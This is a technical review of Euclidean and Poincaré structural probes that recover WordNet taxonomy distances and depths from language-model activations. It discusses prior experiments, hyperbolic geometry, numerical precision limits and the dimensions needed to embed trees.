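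Unlike the distance probe, the depth probe depends on where the origin is. Subtracting the mean activation moves the origin from the root to the average word. In the toy layout, the squared lengths for entity, animal and dog would become 0.45, 0.59 and 1.31 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The order stays the same in this small balanced tree but might not in WordNet, where some branches are far deeper than others. Training an offset vector c along with B, and using hᵢ − c in place of hᵢ, can move the origin back to the root.

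A node's depth in this layout is also the sum of its coordinates, so a linear regression could recover it. *H-Probes* does this with ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

### The main test on WordNet

The most detailed published test of Euclidean probes on WordNet path lengths is still the one by Limisiewicz and Mareček. They ran sentences from the English Web Treebank through BERT-large, using about 12,500 for training. They trained a distance probe to predict the WordNet path length between every pair of nouns and every pair of verbs in each sentence, and a depth probe to predict the depth of every noun and verb. They looked up each synset by the word's dictionary form and part of speech, which distinguishes the noun "dog" from the verb but doesn't distinguish the noun's senses, such as the animal and the frankfurter. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*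 criticises their paper for not saying whether it used ambiguous words.

They compared the standard probe with a version that separates rotation from scaling. Any matrix B can be written as UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal (they rotate or reflect the space without stretching it) and D is diagonal. U has no effect on distances, so the second version uses only Vᵀ, which rotates the activation to a new set of 1,024 axes, and the diagonal of D, which scales each axis. Both versions can represent the same distances. In the second, however, an axis with a scaling weight of zero contributes nothing, so counting the nonzero weights shows how many dimensions the probe uses.

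Limisiewicz and Mareček say that their version, unlike the standard probe, is not convex. But the standard probe is convex only at full rank and only as a function of M. Their version also has to learn the rotation V by gradient descent, and it adds a penalty to the loss when V is not orthogonal. This penalty became small early in training.

On held-out sentences, each probe's best layer gave these Spearman correlations, averaged over six runs:

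| | Distance | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.816 | 0.892 |
| Rotation and scaling | 0.803 | 0.882 |
| Scaling only | 0.560 | 0.572 |

The small losses in the second row probably come from the harder optimisation, since the two versions are mathematically equivalent. The much lower scores for scaling alone show that BERT does not store the taxonomy along its own coordinate axes, so a probe must first find the right directions. The best layer for WordNet distance was the 6th of 24, whereas the best layers for grammatical distance were around the 17th.

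Part of the depth score of 0.892 could come from differences between parts of speech. WordNet's verb hierarchies are much shallower than its noun hierarchy, so a probe that only distinguished nouns from verbs would put many words in roughly the right order. This could raise the score if the correlations rank a sentence's nouns and verbs together, as the paper's description suggests. The distance score could benefit in the same way, because two verbs in the same hierarchy tend to be closer than two nouns. A new study should score nouns separately.

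### Dimensions for distance and depth

Most of the scaling weights shrank almost to zero during training, even with no penalty for using many dimensions. Limisiewicz and Mareček removed every axis with a weight below 0.0001, which left 263 axes for distance and 19 for depth, with practically no change in the correlations. To push the numbers lower, they then added a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights:

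| Penalty strength | Distance: dimensions | Distance: correlation | Depth: dimensions | Depth: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 263 | 0.805 | 19 | 0.884 |
| 0.005 | 92 | 0.792 | 19 | 0.875 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 0.756 | 11 | 0.852 |
| 0.1 | 52 | 0.737 | 10 | 0.836 |

Roughly twenty dimensions are enough to predict depth accurately, but not distance, although *Relation Geometry* later summarised this work as showing that they were enough for both. Predicting distance used 263 dimensions, and although 92 were nearly as good, the correlation had already fallen to 0.737 at 52. The mistake matters here because the Euclidean and Poincaré probes have to predict path length. If 20 Euclidean dimensions were enough for that, a hyperbolic probe would have little room to improve on them.

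The scores for 92, 60 and 52 dimensions probably understate what a Euclidean probe of that size can do, because the penalty eliminates some axes and also shrinks the ones the probe keeps, possibly unevenly. A probe trained directly with k = 52 and no penalty might score higher than 0.737. These scores can help choose a range of k to test, but they cannot replace a Euclidean baseline trained at each k.

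When Limisiewicz and Mareček removed a random half of the 263 axes, the distance correlation fell from 0.805 to 0.722, so no small group of axes is essential. They also trained probes for several tasks together with a shared rotation. On layer 16, the distance probe used 131 axes and the depth probe used 20, 18 of which the distance probe also used. We would expect this overlap from the tree layout, since depth is the distance to the root. Neither probe shared any axes with the probes for grammatical distance and depth on that layer.

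### What the random trees tested

To test how much their probes could memorise, Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained them to predict distances in randomly generated trees. Even on the training sentences, the correlation was only 0.242 for the standard probe and 0.220 for the version with rotation and scaling. They concluded that the probes extract structures from BERT's activations rather than memorising them.

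A low score on the random trees rules out one kind of memorisation, in which the probe learns an arbitrary tree for each sentence, but the probe could still be learning a position for each word. In WordNet, the path length between "dog" and "cat" is 4 in every sentence, so a probe could learn where to put both words from the training sentences and reuse those positions in the test sentences, which contain many of the same words. A probe that did this would still score low on the random trees, where "dog" and "cat" might be 2 apart in one sentence and 7 apart in another.

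A better control is to shuffle the words over the nodes of the taxonomy once and train the probe on the result, which keeps the false distances the same across sentences. Splitting the data by word directly tests whether the probe can place words it was not trained on. Limisiewicz and Mareček describe holding out only sentences, so their score of 0.816 shows that a linear map can recover the distances between mostly familiar words in new contexts. It is weaker evidence that the same map would place an unfamiliar word correctly.

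### Later tests

In *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) repeated the test on a multilingual version of BERT, using 4,000 sentences in each of nine languages. On layer 5, the distance correlation ranged from 0.639 for Slovene to 0.841 for Spanish, with English at 0.756. The depth correlation for English was 0.853.

They then trained a single probe for all nine languages. The average distance correlation fell only from 0.735 to 0.705, so the model seems to encode taxonomy distances in much the same directions across languages. The drop was larger for depth, at 0.079 on average and 0.305 for Arabic. Because the same map has to work for very different vocabularies, the probe is less likely to rely purely on the identity of particular words. But all nine languages were in the training data, so the probe could still have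 learned positions for common words in each.

The WordNet results of Orhan and colleagues are more recent, but the models they probe, Llama 2 and Pythia, date from 2023. There seems to be no published probe of WordNet path lengths on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Nava and Wyart (2026) cite earlier work for the claim that linear maps can recover these distances.

Researchers have used Euclidean distance probes on newer models, but for trees and graphs other than taxonomies. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* applied them to grammar in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. *H-Probes* tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on finding paths through trees. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) combines Hewitt and Manning's distance loss with a loss on angles, so that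 the direction between two points indicates how they are related. The probe recovers graphs described in a text from the activations of Llama 3 8B.

These studies show that the training method works on current models, but not how well those models encode WordNet. When a text describes a graph, the model can compute the distances from that text, but to place "dog" near "cat" in a taxonomy the text never mentions, it has to use what it learned in training.

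## Training the Poincaré probe

Chen and colleagues designed the Poincaré probe for parse trees, but nothing in it is specific to grammar. For a taxonomy, the steps are as follows, with ‖v‖ standing for the length of a vector v:

1. A matrix P with k rows maps the activation h to a vector v = Ph in flat space.
2. The exponential map at the origin moves v into the ball. It keeps the direction of v and changes its length from ‖v‖ to tanh ‖v‖, which is always below 1: p = tanh(‖v‖) v/‖v‖.
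3. A k × k matrix Q transforms p by Möbius multiplication, a form of matrix multiplication whose result stays in the ball: q = tanh((‖Qp‖/‖p‖) artanh ‖p‖) Qp/‖Qp‖.
4. The distance d between words i and j follows from cosh d = 1 + 2‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / ((1 − ‖qᵢ‖²)(1 − ‖qⱼ‖²)).
5. Training adjusts P and Q to reduce the same loss as for the Euclidean probe, (1/N) Σ |tᵢⱼ − d²(i, j)|.

### One matrix is enough

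The matrix Q adds nothing to what the probe can compute. Since p points in the same direction as v, the ratio ‖Qp‖/‖p‖ equals ‖Qv‖/‖v‖. Since artanh undoes tanh, artanh ‖p‖ equals ‖v‖. Their product is ‖Qv‖, so step 3 becomes

q = tanh(‖Qv‖) Qv/‖Qv‖

This is the exponential map of Qv = QPh, so a single matrix A = QP followed by the exponential map gives the same point. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that Q is redundant and that they kept it mainly for numerical stability.

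Without Q, the Poincaré probe is a single linear map followed by hyperbolic distance instead of Euclidean distance, and it has as many trained parameters as a Euclidean probe with the same k. For a 64-dimensional probe on BERT-base, whose activations have 768 dimensions, Q adds 4,096 parameters to the 49,152 in P. Leaving Q out, or giving the Euclidean probe a second matrix too, makes the comparison cleaner. When Chen and colleagues added a second matrix to the Euclidean probe, the share of parse edges it recovered from BERT-base rose from 79.8% to 79.9%.

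### The distance in terms of lengths and angles

A point at ordinary distance ‖q‖ from the centre of the ball is at hyperbolic distance r = 2 artanh ‖q‖ from it. The probe sets ‖q‖ to tanh ‖Ah‖, so

r = 2‖Ah‖

Each word's hyperbolic radius is simply twice the length of its mapped vector. To write the distance between two words in terms of their radii, we can substitute ‖q‖ = tanh(r/2) into the formula in step 4. Two identities help:

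(1 + ‖q‖²)/(1 − ‖q‖²) = cosh r and 2‖q‖/(1 − ‖q‖²) = sinh r

Let θ be the angle between Ahᵢ and Ahⱼ, so that ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² = ‖qᵢ‖² + ‖qⱼ‖² − 2‖qᵢ‖‖qⱼ‖ cos θ. Putting everything over one denominator gives

cosh d = [(1 + ‖qᵢ‖²)(1 + ‖qⱼ‖²) − 4‖qᵢ‖‖qⱼ‖ cos θ] / [(1 − ‖qᵢ‖²)(1 − ‖qⱼ‖²)]

and the identities turn this into

cosh d = cosh rᵢ cosh rⱼ − sinh rᵢ sinh rⱼ cos θ

This is the hyperbolic law of cosines for a triangle whose corners are the two words and the centre of the ball. In flat space, the formula for the same triangle is d² = rᵢ² + rⱼ² − 2rᵢrⱼ cos θ.

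The lengths and angles depend on A only through M = AᵀA. As with the Euclidean probe, rotating all the mapped points therefore leaves the distances unchanged, and runs should be compared by M. But d² is not a linear function of M here, so the convexity argument for the full-rank Euclidean probe does not apply, and the Poincaré probe needs several random starts at every k.

The difference between the two laws depends on how far out the words lie. The table compares them for two words with the same radius at a right angle to each other:

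| Radius of each word | Flat distance | Hyperbolic distance | Route through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.34 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.07 | 9.31 | 10 |
| 15 | 21.21 | 29.31 | 30 |

When the radii are small, cosh x is close to 1 + x²/2 and sinh x is close to x. The hyperbolic law of cosines then reduces to the Euclidean one, so d is approximately 2‖A(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖. This is the distance given by a Euclidean probe with B = 2A, so the Poincaré probe contains the Euclidean probe, up to scale, as a limiting case.

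When the radii are large, the distance d between two words separated by an angle θ at the centre is approximately rᵢ + rⱼ + 2 ln sin(θ/2). For a right angle the last term is only −0.69, so the direct route is hardly shorter than the route through the centre. This makes the probe's distances resemble path lengths in a tree, but only if training pushes the words far enough from the centre.

### The position of the origin

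Adding the same vector to every activation can change the distances in the Poincaré probe but not in the Euclidean one. Suppose that k = 2 and that A maps two words to (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both points have radius 2 and they are on opposite sides of the centre, so their hyperbolic distance is 4. Shifting both points by (3, 0) moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the distance rises to 10.3. Shifting the original points by (0, 3) moves them to (0, 4) and (0, 2), and the distance stays at 4. The Euclidean distance is 2 in all three cases.

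Subtracting the mean puts the average word at the centre, but the best centre is probably nearer the root of the taxonomy, and Chen and colleagues' formulas have no parameter for moving it. As with the depth probe, a trained offset can solve this. Replacing Ah with Ah + b adds k parameters, and the centre is then learned during training.

Two recent probes for other tasks handle the origin in different ways. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a hyperbolic probe to order a model's activations by how uncertain the model is about the next token, and standardises each coordinate before mapping. *HyperGuide* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) maps partial solutions to a problem into the ball and measures each one's depth as its distance from the point for the problem statement rather than from the centre. A taxonomy probe could similarly measure depth from the point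 for "entity", though that word's activation may be a poor stand-in for the top of the tree. This wouldn't change the distances between the other words, so it doesn't replace the offset.

### Curvature and output scale

So far the curvature has been −1. For a ball with curvature −c, the radius is still 2‖Ah‖, but the law of cosines becomes

cosh(√c d) = cosh(√c rᵢ) cosh(√c rⱼ) − sinh(√c rᵢ) sinh(√c rⱼ) cos θ

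Changing the curvature from −1 to −c only changes the scale. A probe with curvature −c and matrix A gives the distances of a probe with curvature −1 and matrix √c A, divided by √c. A researcher can therefore either train c or keep the curvature at −1 and train a multiplier on the output. The multiplier corresponds to 1/√c if the probe predicts path length by distance and to 1/c if it uses squared distance. Training both is unnecessary because infinitely many combinations of c, multiplier and matrix give identical predictions.

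It is important to train either the curvature or a distance multiplier, because there is no reason one hypernym link should equal exactly one unit of squared hyperbolic distance. With the curvature fixed at −1 and no multiplier, the unit in which we count links determines how far out the words lie. If we counted each link as 2, the Euclidean probe would only need a larger B, but the Poincaré probe would have to place the words further apart, where curvature affects the distances more, and would fit differently.

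The probe becomes Euclidean as c approaches 0, so a steady decrease in c during training suggests that a flat probe fits the data better. Researchers should report the final value of c with the typical radius r, because √c r determines how strongly curvature affects the distances.

Zhang and colleagues train c but fix the scale of the mapped vectors, dividing them by a running average of their length so that a typical word has radius 2. They need a fixed scale because their loss only enforces the right order, with a small margin, and gives the distances no natural unit. Liu and colleagues also train on order. A ranking loss would suit a taxonomy study that reports only Spearman correlation, but the Euclidean probe would have to use it as well, and neither probe's output would then estimate path length.

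### Precision

A point at hyperbolic radius r lies at an ordinary distance of tanh(r/2) from the centre, which leaves a gap of about 2e⁻ʳ to the edge of the ball. As r grows, this gap soon becomes too small for the computer to represent. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and the gap reaches that size at r = 17.3. For 64-bit numbers, the spacing is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the limit is r = 37.4, close to the value of about 38 given in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* (Mishne, Wan and colleagues, 2022). Beyond the limit, the point rounds to the edge, where the distance formula divides by zero.

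Two synsets that are each 15 links below the root, on branches that split at the root, have a path length of 30. If the probe fits hyperbolic distance to path length, with curvature −1, each point needs a radius (its hyperbolic distance from the origin) of about 15. That puts it 6 × 10⁻⁷ from the edge of the ball, about ten times the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers there, and rounding can shift the radius by up to 0.05. If the probe fits squared distance instead, the points only need to be √30 ≈ 5.5 apart. Each can then have a radius of 2.7 and be 0.12 from the edge, where rounding is not a concern.

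Sensitivity to small changes in direction is a more serious problem for the direct fit than rounding. Siblings are two links apart, and at radius 15 two points at distance 2 differ in direction by only 1.4 millionths of a radian. A word's activation varies far more than that between sentences. If the angle were 0.01 radians too large, the predicted path length would be about 19 instead of 2. With squared distance, siblings at radius 2.7 are 0.2 radians (11 degrees) apart, and the same error would raise the prediction only to about 2.2. Squaring therefore makes the Poincaré probe much easier to train, whether or not it makes the best use of hyperbolic space. A trained output multiplier also helps. A multiplier of 5, which corresponds to a curvature of −0.04, reduces the radius the direct fit needs from 15 to 3.

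Software usually imposes tighter limits than the number format does. Geoopt, which supplies the distance function for Chen and colleagues, has a function that pulls points back from the edge of the ball. At curvature −1, it limits the norm to 0.996 for 32-bit numbers, a radius of 6.2, and to 0.99999 for 64-bit numbers, a radius of 12.2. Two points within these limits can be at most 12.4 apart in 32-bit and 24.4 apart in 64-bit, so neither setting can fit a path length of 30 directly. Facebook's *Source code for hype.poincare* (2018), written for the free embeddings of Nickel and Kiela, has a default margin of 0.00001, the same as Geoopt's for 64-bit numbers.

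Geoopt has a second limit inside the distance calculation, which keeps the result below about 16.8 in either format. A pair that hits this limit stops contributing to the gradient, so the probe cannot correct its error. The only sign of this in the output would be a cluster of predictions at the same value. The library's basic exponential map doesn't call the clipping function, so anyone using it should check whether the surrounding code does, and count how many points reach a limit during training.

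Language models often run in 16-bit formats, which are even less precise. *sHGCN* (2025), a paper on hyperbolic graph networks, proves that in standard 16-bit arithmetic the exponential map sends any vector with norm above 5 to the boundary. Converting the activations to 64-bit numbers before applying the probe is therefore safest, and it adds little computation because the probe is small.

### The Lorentz model

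The Lorentz model represents the same hyperbolic space using k + 1 coordinates on a curved sheet instead of k coordinates in a ball. The point at radius r in the direction of a unit vector u has coordinates (cosh r, u sinh r). Substituting these coordinates into the distance formula that Mishne and colleagues give for this model produces the law of cosines above. A Lorentz probe and a Poincaré probe with the same A are therefore equivalent if their radii match. The Lorentz exponential map gives r = ‖Ah‖, while the map used by Chen and colleagues gives r = 2‖Ah‖. Mishne and colleagues note that papers often overlook this factor of 2, which can make comparisons between the two models unfair.

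Changing to the Lorentz model doesn't remove the precision limit. Mishne and colleagues find that in 64-bit arithmetic, the Lorentz model represents points correctly only up to a radius of about 19, half the limit for the ball. By the same reasoning, the limit in 32-bit arithmetic is about 9. The *Numerical Stability Guide* of one hyperbolic software library similarly describes 32-bit numbers as insufficient for distances above about 10. However, a point beyond the Lorentz limit still has usable coordinates, whereas a point beyond the ball's limit collapses onto the edge.

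In practice, the probe needs neither set of coordinates, because the radii and directions are available directly from Ah. The law of cosines is inaccurate for close neighbours far from the centre, since it subtracts two huge and nearly equal numbers. An equivalent form avoids the subtraction:

cosh d = cosh(rᵢ − rⱼ) + ½ sinh rᵢ sinh rⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

Here uᵢ and uⱼ are the unit vectors in the directions of Ahᵢ and Ahⱼ. The code should also keep the right-hand side slightly above 1, because the slope of inverse cosh is infinite when two points coincide. The software can then return an undefined gradient even though the gradient of d² is finite.

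### Starting values and learning rates

The probe's outputs lie in hyperbolic space, but its parameters are ordinary matrix entries, so Chen and colleagues trained it with the standard Adam optimiser. They used the same initial learning rate as Hewitt and Manning, 0.001. An optimiser adapted to curved space is needed only if some parameters are themselves points in the Poincaré ball, such as a trained position for the root.

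Experiments by Mishne and colleagues suggest that keeping the parameters in flat space is also the better choice. They fitted small trees in two hyperbolic dimensions. For one tree, training the points directly in the ball gave an average distortion of 1.046 and an embedding only 4.9 units across. Training flat vectors and applying the exponential map gave a distortion of 1.016 and an embedding 10.9 units across, and training in the Lorentz model gave 1.018 and 10.2. Near the edge of the ball, gradient steps become too small to move the points further out.

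The size of the starting entries in A matters more than in the Euclidean probe. An activation with 1,024 standardised coordinates has a length of about 32. If A has 64 rows of random entries with standard deviation σ, the mapped vector has a length of about 256σ, and the radius is about 512σ. With σ = 0.004, a typical word starts at radius 2. With σ = 0.05, it starts at radius 26, far past the 32-bit limit. Adam's first steps change each entry by about the learning rate, so when σ = 0.004, a rate of 0.001 changes a typical entry by about a quarter of its size. Smaller rates are worth trying, and the rate should be chosen separately for each probe, using validation words.

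Another option is to initialise the Poincaré probe from a trained Euclidean probe by setting A = B/2 and c close to 0. The Poincaré probe then begins with nearly the same predictions as the Euclidean one, and training can increase the curvature if that helps. If a randomly initialised Poincaré probe scores below the Euclidean probe, retraining it from this starting point can test whether poor optimisation was the reason. Chen and colleagues advise doing several runs without fixed random seeds and reporting the mean and variance, although their paper's main results include no measure of spread.

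### The original experiment on syntax

Chen and colleagues tested the probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, with the data preparation of Hewitt and Manning. They limited the Poincaré probe to 64 dimensions. For each sentence, they connected the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted how many of the true edges it contained. They also computed the Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances:

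| Input | Edges (%), Euclidean | Edges (%), Poincaré | Correlation, Euclidean | Correlation, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Linear | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The Poincaré probe gained 2.6 to 4.2 points in edge recovery on the inputs that carry syntax and nothing on ELMo0 and Linear, the baselines without syntax. It is debatable whether two baselines are enough to show that the probe is not just a stronger parser.

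Chen and colleagues also varied several conditions on BERT-base:

- **Dimension.** The Poincaré probe's advantage was largest at low k. Both probes reached their best scores at about k = 64, with no improvement beyond it.
- **Sentence length.** The advantage grew with sentence length. The two probes disagreed mainly about long edges, and the Poincaré probe found more of the edge types that tend to link distant words.
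- **Curvature.** The best value was about −1. As the curvature approached 0, the scores approached those of the Euclidean probe.

The curvature result should not be applied to WordNet. These probes had no output multiplier, so the best curvature also depends on the unit of distance and the size of the trees. The longest paths in WordNet are longer than those in most sentences.

A further test with two-dimensional probes, trained on distance and depth together, gave a much larger gap:

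| Curvature | Edges (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Euclidean) | 24.3 | 0.51 |
| −0.1 | 38.7 | 0.68 |
| −0.5 | 39.1 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 40.5 | 0.70 |

Most of the gain came between curvatures of 0 and −0.1, which is surprising because such weak curvature hardly changes the distances. For two words 8 links apart, equally far from the centre and at a right angle, a curvature of −0.1 reduces the radius they need by about 3%. A 14-point gain from such a small change suggests that the flat probe may have trained badly, since we saw that Euclidean probes at very low k can get stuck at different losses. Repeating the test with several starts and with curvatures such as −0.001 would show whether it did.

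The depth results give another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues predict a word's depth as its squared hyperbolic distance from the centre. That distance is 2‖Ah‖, so the prediction is 4‖Ah‖², which is the Euclidean depth probe with B = 2A. Yet the two probes scored differently. On BERT-base, the Poincaré probe identified the root of the sentence 91.3% of the time and the Euclidean probe 88.0%. On ELMo0, the depth correlations were 0.49 for the Poincaré probe and 0.56 for the Euclidean probe. Curvature cannot explain these gaps. They could come from the extra matrix Q, the optimisation, random variation or the number of dimensions, since the Euclidean probes seem to have had up to 768. The same differences in set-up may account for some of the Poincaré probe's gain in predicting distance.

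Making the Euclidean probe non-linear removed the gap on BERT-base. Chen and colleagues gave it two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them, and tried three such functions. All three versions matched the Poincaré probe's correlation of 0.88 and recovered between 84.0% and 84.5% of edges, compared with 83.7% for the Poincaré probe. The advantage is therefore not specific to hyperbolic distance. But on ELMo0, the non-linear probes recovered about 3 points more than the linear one, while the Poincaré probe recovered slightly less than the linear one, so extra capacity is a less likely explanation for the Poincaré probe's gain on BERT than for theirs.

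The GRU version of the probe, which learns to parse by itself, shows that a hyperbolic output can help even when the language model did not supply the tree. On ELMo0, the GRU recovered 74.1% of edges with a Poincaré output and 68.4% with a Euclidean one. This 5.7-point gap is larger than the 4.4 points between the plain probes on BERT-base in the same joint training. On ELMo1, however, the Poincaré output had no advantage, with the GRU scoring 87.4% compared with 87.8% for the Euclidean output.

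### Predicting distance without squaring

Auyespek, Mach and Assylbekov (2021), in *Hyperbolic Embedding for Finding Syntax in BERT*, asked whether hyperbolic distance could match parse distance directly. They argue that unsquared distances are easier to interpret, since the distance in the ball then corresponds to the number of edges. They used a different corpus, the English Universal Dependencies treebank, and compared three ways of mapping x = Bh into the ball:

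- the exponential map, which gives a norm of tanh ‖x‖
- a gnomonic map, which gives ‖x‖/√(1 + ‖x‖²)
- a hyperboloid map, which gives ‖x‖/(1 + √(1 + ‖x‖²))

These are the best results for each probe:

| Probe | Edges (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, squared | 79.17 | 0.809 |
| Exponential | 78.82 | 0.840 |
| Gnomonic | 78.51 | 0.838 |
| Hyperboloid | 78.51 | 0.839 |

The hyperbolic probes ranked the distances better than the Euclidean probe but recovered slightly fewer edges. They outperformed it at low dimensions, and the gap narrowed above 16 dimensions. Auyespek and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic space fits trees better, but their best results support this only for the correlation.

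In Chen and colleagues' study, the Poincaré probe scored best on both measures. Squaring the distance may explain why the two studies' results differ, since both use the same exponential map, but the corpora also differ and neither study reports how much scores vary between runs. Parse trees are also a mild test of unsquared distance, because a path of 10 edges needs a radius of only about 5, compared with 15 in the WordNet example.

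The new hyperboloid and gnomonic maps grow more slowly than the exponential map. Before the final Möbius step, they give radii of arsinh ‖x‖ and 2 arsinh ‖x‖ respectively, which grow only logarithmically for long vectors. To reach radius 15, the exponential map needs a vector of length 7.5, the gnomonic map one of about 900 and the hyperboloid map one of about 1.6 million. The slower growth protects against overshooting the edge of the ball, but the new maps also make the probe harder to compare with a Euclidean one, because the second matrix is no longer redundant. It now acts after a non-linear change of length, which gives the probe up to k² more useful parameters. The gnomonic and hyperboloid probes can also represent exactly the same functions, since doubling the second matrix in the hyperboloid probe reproduces the gnomonic one. That would explain their almost identical scores.

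Both studies used BERT. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* (2026) compares Euclidean and hyperbolic probes on newer models solving logic problems. The hyperbolic probes performed steadily across layers, while the Euclidean probes became much worse at the final layer of DeepSeek-R1 but not at that of Qwen2.5. A comparison at only one layer of one model could therefore have shown either a large hyperbolic advantage or hardly any.

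## How many dimensions each geometry needs to hold a tree

Geometry limits how accurately k coordinates can represent a taxonomy, regardless of the language model. The limit depends on whether path length must match distance or squared distance. The usual argument for hyperbolic space assumes plain distance, but most probes use squared distance.

### Squared Euclidean distance

The layout with one axis per link fits a tree of n nodes exactly in n − 1 dimensions, and no exact layout uses fewer. In the toy taxonomy, dog is one link from animal and animal is one link from entity, so dog is two links from entity. The squared distances must be 1, 1 and 2, so by Pythagoras' theorem the two links meet at a right angle. A similar calculation with the four ends of any two separate links shows that those links are also perpendicular, and n − 1 mutually perpendicular links need n − 1 dimensions. A tree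 pruned from 82,115 nouns therefore needs 82,114 dimensions.

An approximate layout needs far fewer. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random projections, some linear map into k dimensions keeps every squared distance among n points within a fraction ε of its original value, provided that

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 82,115 nouns, this gives 544 dimensions at an error of 50% and about 9,700 at 10%. The permitted error affects the result much more than the number of nouns does, since doubling the nouns adds only about 33 dimensions at 50% error. The 10% guarantee needs more dimensions than a BERT-large activation has.

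These dimension counts are sufficient but may not be necessary. The guarantee must hold for even the worst of 3.4 billion pairs, and most pairs have much smaller errors. As in a random branch embedding, the relative error for a single pair has a standard deviation of √(2/k), which is 45% at k = 10, 18% at k = 64 and 6% at k = 544. A trained map should also be more accurate than a random one, because it can use its coordinates for the splits that separate the most pairs. A Euclidean probe with 64 dimensions could therefore order path lengths fairly well if the activations contain something like the one-axis-per-link layout.

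### Plain hyperbolic distance

Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, proved that two hyperbolic dimensions are enough for any finite tree, with distortion as close to 1 as we like. The construction works outwards from the root:

1. Put the root anywhere and divide the directions around it into separate wedges, one for each child.
2. Place each child inside its wedge at a fixed distance τ from the root.
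3. At each child, reserve a wedge that faces back to the parent and divide the remaining directions among the child's own children.
4. Repeat down to the leaves, using the same τ for every link.

If τ is large enough, each subtree stays inside its wedge. Every link then has exactly the right length, up to the common scale τ. Only distances between nodes that are not neighbours have errors, because the direct route between them bypasses the nodes in between and is shorter than the path through the tree.

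In hyperbolic space, cutting the corner between two links saves at most a fixed distance, which depends on the angle at the corner but not on the length of the links. Making the links longer makes the saving a smaller share of the total. In flat space, the saving grows in proportion to the links, so its share stays the same. For plain distance in the flat plane, *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2002) guarantees only a distortion that grows as the square root of the number of nodes.

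De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, point out that trees cannot be embedded with distortion arbitrarily close to 1 under plain Euclidean distance, no matter how many dimensions are used. This is a strong argument for hyperbolic space over plain Euclidean distance, but it does not apply to the standard Euclidean probe, which uses squared distance.

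The hyperbolic plane also has a hidden cost. De Sa and colleagues show that a coordinate needs roughly d bits to represent a hyperbolic distance of d, whereas a Euclidean coordinate needs only about log d. They worked out what Sarkar's construction needs for a connected part of WordNet with 74,374 nouns, in which one noun has 404 neighbours:

| Distortion at most | Length of each link | Bits per coordinate |
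|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.9 | 495 |
| 1.1 | 126.1 | 2,877 |

64-bit numbers can represent points in the ball only up to a radius of about 37, which is less than a third of the length of a single link in the second row, so no probe using 64-bit arithmetic can come near the two-dimensional guarantee.

A tree's depth increases the number of bits needed more than its size does. An evolutionary tree of mosses with only 344 nodes needs 2,361 bits for a distortion of 1.1, nearly as many as WordNet, because its paths are long. The number of bits grows in proportion to the longest path, but only with the logarithm of the largest number of neighbours any node has.

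Extra dimensions reduce the number of bits needed because they give each node more room for its children, so the links can be shorter. By De Sa and colleagues' bound, this benefit stops at about seven dimensions for a node with 404 neighbours, and the number of bits still grows with the longest path divided by ε. They also say that ten dimensions reduce the requirement for WordNet from almost 500 bits to 32. That is probably enough to keep each noun's neighbours nearest to it, but not for low distortion, since their bound is on the order of 300 bits for paths of 30 links and ε = 0.1.

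*Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2025) addresses both problems. Its method, HS-DTE, lowers distortion by spreading each node's children more evenly over a sphere around the node. It also aims to provide the extra precision in a form that GPUs can use, since they do not support the arithmetic used in earlier constructions. The resulting reference embedding is better, but a probe could not reproduce it because the probe's linear map cannot place each node freely.

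Training does not find these layouts easily either. De Sa and colleagues measured the average relative error in path length for two small trees:

| Method | Balanced tree, 40 nodes | Moss tree, 344 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, two dimensions | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Gradient training | 3.4% | 23.7% |
| Gradient training, started from a construction | 2.0% | 9.2% |

The trained embeddings had up to 200 dimensions but were still less accurate than a two-dimensional construction. On the moss tree, even training from a good starting point left an error fifteen times as large as the construction's. A poor score from a trained hyperbolic embedding may therefore be weak evidence about how well hyperbolic space can represent a tree. The paper reports only a ranking score for WordNet, not this error.

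### What squaring changes

A root with three children shows why the choice of target matters. The root is at the origin of the plane, and the children are at distance r from it, 120° apart. Any two children are two links apart and each is one link from the root, so the distance between two children should be twice the distance from the root to a child.

For two points at the same radius r, separated by an angle θ, the law of cosines simplifies to

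sinh(d/2) = sinh r sin(θ/2)

With θ = 120°, this gives:

| Link length r | Child–child distance ÷ r | Square of that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plane, any r | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 3.63 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.77 |
| Target | 2 | 2 |

If the probe predicts path length by plain distance, the middle column should be 2. The value for the Euclidean plane is below 2, while the values for hyperbolic space get closer to 2 as the links get longer, which is a small example of Sarkar's result.

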